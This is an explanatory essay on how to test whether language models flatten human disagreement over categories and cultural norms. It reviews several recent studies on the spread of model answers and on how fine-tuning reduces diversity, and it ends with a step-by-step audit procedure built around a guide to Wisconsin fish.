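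Wu and Bodhwani think that demographic labels are most defensible for defining a population and checking how well a system serves it, not for assuming what its members believe. A developer can follow this advice and still use knowledge about groups as a first guess that the user's own answers can quickly overturn. Suppose a user belongs to the minority, three quarters of whose members find the greeting friendly. The odds that she does too are 3 to 1. The system then asks her about a similar post on which the two readings differ, and she calls it hateful. If people answer according to their own reading 90% of the time, her answer divides the odds by 9. They fall to 1 to 3, so she probably doesn't find the greeting friendly.

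Often the system doesn't need to label the user by group. It can begin with the most common scheme, ask the user when the difference between schemes matters, and remember her answer if she agrees. This also avoids collecting data about race or religion that she may not want to share. The system should show her which scheme it is using and let her change it, so that she can correct a wrong guess.

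## Checking whether a model has flattened human disagreement

A user can switch to another classification scheme only if the system can still apply it. Training can remove that ability without anyone noticing, because a model that gives everyone the most common answer does well on most tests. A developer who wants her system to preserve people's disagreements has to test for that separately.

### What accuracy misses

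Suppose we ask 100 people whether whales are fish and whether dolphins are fish. Forty say yes to both and 60 say no to both. Three models then simulate 100 people each. The first always answers no. The second answers each question separately, saying yes at random 40% of the time. The third simulates 40 people who say yes to both and 60 who say no to both.

| | Majority answers right | Match with a randomly chosen real person | "Yes" to the whale | Same answer to both questions |
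|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | | | 40% | 100% |
| First model | 2 of 2 | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Second model | 2 of 2 | 52% | 40% | 52% |
| Third model | 2 of 2 | 52% | 40% | 100% |

All three models get the majority's answers right. The first model also predicts individual people's answers best, even though it reproduces none of the minority's answers. Without information about which group a person belongs to, a model scores highest by always predicting the larger group's answer.

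A developer can detect the first model's flaw by checking the spread of answers, because its simulated people never disagree. That check misses the second model's flaw. The second model produces the right share of yeses, but it often simulates someone who says a whale is a fish and a dolphin isn't. To detect this, the developer has to check the grouping, which is the pattern of which answers go together. She can also measure the strength of consensus, which is how much of the variation in the answers a single shared key explains.

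*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) found the same problem in real data. The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries about their values and beliefs. Ziaei gave language models short descriptions of respondents from 12 countries and asked them to predict each person's answers to six questions. The most accurate model, a version of the open model Tulu 3 that Ziaei had trained on other answers from the survey, got 57.9% right. Predicting that everyone in a country would give its most common answer to each question would have got 63.2% right, while showing no disagreement within any country.

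Ziaei also divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of people's answers. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's. Training on the survey raised the model's accuracy from 49.7% to 57.9% but lowered this ratio from 0.64 to 0.50. The ratio was between 0.70 and 0.87 in the five Western countries and 0.11 in Nigeria.

One question asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, but the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. A developer may well want a chatbot to say "never" when asked for its own view, but that answer is false as a description of Kenyans' views and would mislead anyone planning a campaign against domestic violence there.

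A model that has to pick one answer per person inevitably loses some spread, because people with the same description can still answer differently. Ziaei calculates that the best possible predictor would have a ratio of about 0.31 on average. The ratios for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya were lower than that, so the model missed differences that could be predicted even from the short descriptions. It is fairer to ask the model what share of people would give each answer. When Ziaei did this with GPT-4o and drew answers at random according to those shares, the spread on the question about wife-beating returned, but accuracy fell by 12 percentage points. The whale example shows why a more faithful model can score worse.

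To test whether models reproduce which answers go together, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, simulated ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, answering 193 questions from the same survey. They either told a small model, Phi-3, to answer as a member of the group, or used OpinionGPT, which has a separate version for each group trained on Reddit posts. OpinionGPT came closer to people's answers on single questions. The researchers then calculated, for every pair of questions, whether groups that scored high on one also scored high on the other. Both methods matched the human pattern badly, with a correlation of 0.16 for Phi-3 and 0.09 for OpinionGPT, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the human respondents. Because these correlations are based on the averages of ten groups, they don't show whether the models combine answers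 as individual people do.

### Ten language models as informants

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor measured the strength of consensus by treating ten language models as informants on 146 questions from the World Values Survey, in 12 domains such as religious values and migration. They chose five countries with little ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five with much more diversity (the United States, Mexico, Malaysia, Colombia and Peru). Each model answered every question in six wordings, most of which asked how someone from the country would answer. That gave 60 sets of answers per country.

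The first analysis pooled the models with the human respondents and estimated everyone's competence. People's average competence was higher than any model's in five domains, including well-being and migration, but models scored higher than people in some others. Competence measures only how close a respondent's answers are to the majority's, so a model that had flattened human disagreement would score high.

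Next they estimated one answer key from the people and another from the models, and compared the two keys with two measures:

consensus consistency = share of questions on which the two keys give the same answer

difference in variance = share of variation that the first factor explains among the models − the same share among the people

The answer in each key is an average weighted by competence and rounded to a whole number. A positive difference in variance means that the models agree with one another more than people do. Three domains show different patterns:

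| Domain | Consistency, less diverse countries | Difference in variance | Consistency, more diverse countries | Difference in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 0.88 | +0.121 | 0.80 | +0.228 |
| Science and technology | 0.48 | +0.150 | 0.36 | +0.202 |
| Well-being | 0.36 | −0.305 | 0.44 | −0.031 |

The survey's corruption questions ask how many officials, executives or journalists are corrupt, from none to all. On these, the models usually gave the same answer as people but agreed on it more strongly, which Pothugunta and Lalor call consensus inflation. On science and technology, the models also agreed more than people did, but mostly on different answers from people's. On well-being, the models had no coherent answer in the less diverse countries, although people there largely agreed. In the more diverse countries, the models agreed almost as strongly as people did, but mostly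 on different answers.

The low consistency for science may be partly due to the answer scale. People rated statements about science from 1 to 10 but answered questions about corruption on a four-point scale. If people's average were 7.6 and the models' 7.4, the keys would be 8 and 7 and count as different. The well-being questions are about how often the respondent's family has gone without things such as food, medicine or shelter, not about opinions, and a model has no family to report on. The paper also lists only five questions for each of these domains, and two informants can easily match on five questions by luck.

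The difference in variance is harder to interpret because the 60 sets of answers don't come from 60 independent informants. Each of the ten models supplied six sets, and five of the models were versions of Qwen. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, four personas run on one model were unanimous on about 90% of the scenarios. The wording of the questions also matters, because ten well-informed people asked what a Dutch person would say should agree more than ten Dutch people speaking for themselves. A positive difference therefore doesn't prove flattening unless the researcher has asked the model to answer as a range of different people.

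The study also used models that were old by the time it appeared, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Phi-3, so its figures are weak evidence about current systems. The method is more useful, since a developer can repeat it with a newer model and better prompts.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

A model can also make groups look more alike than they are. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested this in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, using a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Respondents rated 15 behaviours, such as talking, flirting or reading a newspaper, for how appropriate they were in each of ten situations. The researchers asked GPT-5 to estimate each society's average rating for each of the 150 combinations. GPT-5's estimates varied 49% as much between societies as the survey averages did.

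They then registered their prediction in advance and repeated the test with three later models, all of which made the same error:

| Model | Variation between societies, compared with the survey | Correlation with the survey across societies | Average error in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | −0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | −0.44 |

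The first column shows an error of size, and the second an error of pattern, because the models were often wrong about which societies were stricter. The last column, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, shows that the models rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did. Within each society, the models spread their ratings of the scenarios more widely than people did, so they weren't just avoiding extreme numbers.

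A developer might think of correcting the first error by doubling the differences between societies. The second error makes that a bad idea. Take a scenario with GPT-5's average figures, and ignore errors in level. Measured in units of the survey's variance between societies, the squared error is

1 + 0.49² − 2 × 0.27 × 0.49 = 0.98

GPT-5's estimates are hardly better than assuming that all societies are the same, which would give an error of 1. Doubling the differences it estimates between societies would raise the error to 1.43. Larger differences won't help until the model has better information about which societies differ.

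The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this is because people write more about differences in what they find vulgar. Prompts in the local language removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in variation, depending on the model, but the added differences weren't always accurate. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic.

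When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth model's ratings were second closest to its US estimates. A user who doesn't say where she lives may therefore get something like the model's idea of American norms.

The survey's samples were not representative, and on average 70% of the participants were students. This probably doesn't explain the result, since the students' averages were nearly the same as everyone's, and asking GPT-5 about students specifically hardly improved its estimates. The study compares only averages, so it can't show whether the models also flatten disagreement within a society.

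People who judge answers one at a time won't notice this kind of flattening. Wu and Piper (*Lessons Without Borders?*, 2026) asked several models and people from 14 language communities for the moral of the same 14 stories. Raters preferred the morals from the leading models, GPT-4o and Gemini, but those morals varied much less between languages than people's did. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026) examined mathematics problems that Gemini, Claude and GPT had adapted for different cultures. A single adapted problem often looked suitably local, but the same names, foods and places recurred across problems, and variety fell in all 21 combinations of language and model.

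### From values to categories

Two neighbours can agree about what counts as flirting and disagree about whether it is acceptable in a library. Studies of values and norms therefore don't measure whether a model has flattened people's categories. They do give us reason to suspect it, because developers use the same training for both, and that training can favour the typical answer on any subject. But we can't infer from a ratio of 0.49 for norms that the ratio for a category such as fish would be similar.

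A few questions in the World Values Survey do concern a category. Respondents rate how essential features such as free elections, civil rights and obedience to rulers are to democracy. In the domain that contains these questions, Pothugunta and Lalor found a consistency of 0.49 in the less diverse countries and 0.24 in the more diverse ones. These questions also use a ten-point scale, and the domain includes questions on other subjects, so this is only a hint that models misjudge what people in different countries mean by "democracy".

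Much of the work on categories compares a model with the average person. *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (Sawyer, Roberts and Moore, 2025) showed that two small models often describe pictures at the level people prefer, such as "dog" rather than "animal". *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compared similarity judgements from 77 models with a single map based on many people's answers. A model could score perfectly on either test and still be unable to represent anyone who categorises things in an unusual way.

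Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) ran an early test of diversity in models' answers in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*. They gave ten small open models the questions Marti and colleagues had used to find different concepts of a finch. To simulate different people, they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, or began the prompt with a description of a person, an unrelated sentence or scrambled words.

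They also asked each simulated person twice for the colour that goes best with each of 199 words. If people have their own associations, one person's two answers will be closer together than answers from two different people, whereas if everyone shares the same vague association, they will differ just as much. The average gap between the variation across people and the variation within one person was 15.82 for real people and smaller for every model.

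In the finch task, only a few models reached the human level of diversity. Murthy and colleagues compared models before and after alignment training on human or AI preferences, and found that the aligned versions were generally less diverse in both tasks. The average effect was small, about 0.08 on a measure from 0 to 1 in the finch task and 0.5 in the colour task.

In the finch task, two simulated people agreed no more often than two real people, and sometimes less. But the clustering method rarely found more than one concept among the simulated people, so their disagreements were mostly noise, like those of the second model in the whale example. A developer who checked only how often simulated people disagreed would have missed this problem. Unrelated or scrambled text increased diversity more than descriptions of people did.

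These models had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Two later studies came closer to testing categories across languages. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (Wang, Chersoni and Huang, 2026) studied "this" and "that" and their Chinese equivalents, which divide space into near and far. English and Chinese speakers interpreted the words differently, but five recent models showed no such difference. The models also had trouble with the contrast between near and far, so they may have failed the whole task, not just its cultural part.

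A model can also exaggerate human disagreement. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that all the models shared 13 colour terms in Spanish but only six or seven in Italian, Portuguese and French. The paper attributes this to training data, since such closely related languages should give more similar results. When a model's categories vary between languages, the cause may therefore be gaps in its data rather than differences between speakers.

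### Name a tree

The largest recent test, Parikh's *The One-Word Census* (October 2026), gave 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Most models answered each prompt eight times. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers for trees, while 31% of American undergraduates in an older study named an oak first. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories that could be compared. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers, compared with 36% of the students'.

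The models almost never gave some answers that were common among the students. Fourteen percent of the students named an orange first when asked for a fruit, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were oranges. Countries were one of the two exceptions, because two thirds of the students named the United States and the models' answers were more varied.

The comparison is imperfect because the students listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used the first one, while the models gave only one word. The students also answered in about 2004 and came from one country, although a broader group would probably have varied more. The test shows which members of a category a model names first, not which things it would classify as members. A model that always names an oak may still classify an elm correctly as a tree. The narrow range of answers matters when a system writes examples for a textbook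 or invents a hundred survey respondents.

Asking for variety doesn't solve the problem. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, they gave 12 different answers instead of four, but 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

Parikh could count identical words, but longer answers are harder to compare. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues argued that language models form an "artificial hivemind", partly because different models' answers to the same prompt had very similar embeddings. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed that between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers with quite different ideas also scored above the similarity threshold of 0.8, because answers to one prompt share a subject and a style. Pairs in the original study passed the threshold two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained.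 But Jiang and colleagues had not collected human answers to the same prompts, so we don't know whether people's answers would have been more varied.

### When the variety disappears

To make a chat model, developers usually train a base model to predict text, then train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then on preferences or other rewards. Supervised fine-tuning seems to remove the most variety. In Parikh's tests of the OLMo 3.1 32B family, the share of answers that matched the most common answer of the 105 models rose from 23% to 54% with supervised fine-tuning, and then only to 57% by the end of training. In Ziaei's study, supervised fine-tuning cut the ratio of model spread to human spread from 1.22 to 0.59 and raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

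Some of the lost variety wasn't worth keeping. A ratio of 1.22 means the base model's answers varied more than people's, and base models often produce text that doesn't answer the question. Parikh also found that base models already tended to rank the most common answer first among the likely ones, so fine-tuning may strengthen an existing preference.

The effect of alignment may have looked small in Murthy and colleagues' study because their comparison began after supervised fine-tuning, the stage that later studies found most important. Nearly all the models they called non-aligned had already been through it, and the one exception gave too many unusable answers to include.

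According to Parikh, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional from one release to the next, but several recent Claude models became less so. Parikh found no clear trend across all the companies after separating small models from large ones. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that, among models trained to follow instructions, larger ones mostly told less varied stories.

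A system's settings can also matter. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to the model's weights, not to step-by-step reasoning before answering. Yet 22 of 25 models in Parikh's census gave more conventional answers with reasoning switched on. A developer should test her system with the settings that users will get.

### An audit, step by step

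Suppose a developer has built a guide to Wisconsin fish that should be able to group them as either the Menominee or the majority-culture experts would. She could check it in this order.

1. Write down which disagreements the system should keep, and for what use. The guide should keep different ways of grouping fish, but not different opinions about the legal catch limit. Warning sign: nobody on the project can name a disagreement that the system ought to preserve.

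2. Choose questions on which people are likely to differ, along with some on which they agree. A model can suggest questions but shouldn't have the last word. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), simulated people predicted well which questions would get high or low answers, but in a pilot they got the direction of the difference between ideological groups right on only 12 of 32 questions. Warning sign: every question has an obvious majority answer.

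3. Collect individual answers from people in each group, and ask some of them again a few weeks later. Then split each group at random and compare the halves, which shows how well a perfect model could do. Warning sign: people contradict themselves as often as they contradict one another, so there may be no stable disagreement to keep.

4. Put the same questions to the system in fresh conversations. Ask it to answer as many different people from each group, and separately to estimate what share of each group would give each answer. Repeat this with other wordings and in the group's own language. Warning sign: changing the wording alters the answers more than changing the group does.

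5. Calculate accuracy, and compare it with the accuracy of always giving each group's most common answer. Warning sign: a new version of the system is more accurate, but its score has only moved closer to that of the constant answer.

6. Measure the spread for each group and each question, and the differences between the groups. An average over all groups could hide a result like Nigeria's. Warning sign: the ratio of the system's spread to people's is far below 1 for one group. A ratio well above 1 is also a bad sign, because it usually means noise.

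7. Check the grouping. If people who put trout with other river fish also tend to put suckers there, the simulated people should do the same. The developer can run the same clustering method on both sets of answers. Warning sign: the spread is right, but the simulated people don't form the groups that real people do, or they form groups that no real person belongs to.

8. Run a consensus analysis on equal numbers of real and simulated people, and look at the disputed questions separately. Warning sign: the simulated people agree strongly on a question that divides the real ones.

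9. Show members of each group a whole set of the system's answers, including several that are meant to represent people like them. Raters who see one answer at a time may prefer the flattened version. Warning sign: the Menominee experts recognise the majority-culture grouping in the guide but can't find their own.

10. Repeat steps 4 to 8 after every stage of training and every change of model or settings, using the same questions. Keep some of them out of the training data, so that the system can't simply learn the right shares. Warning sign: the spread falls after fine-tuning while accuracy stays the same or improves.
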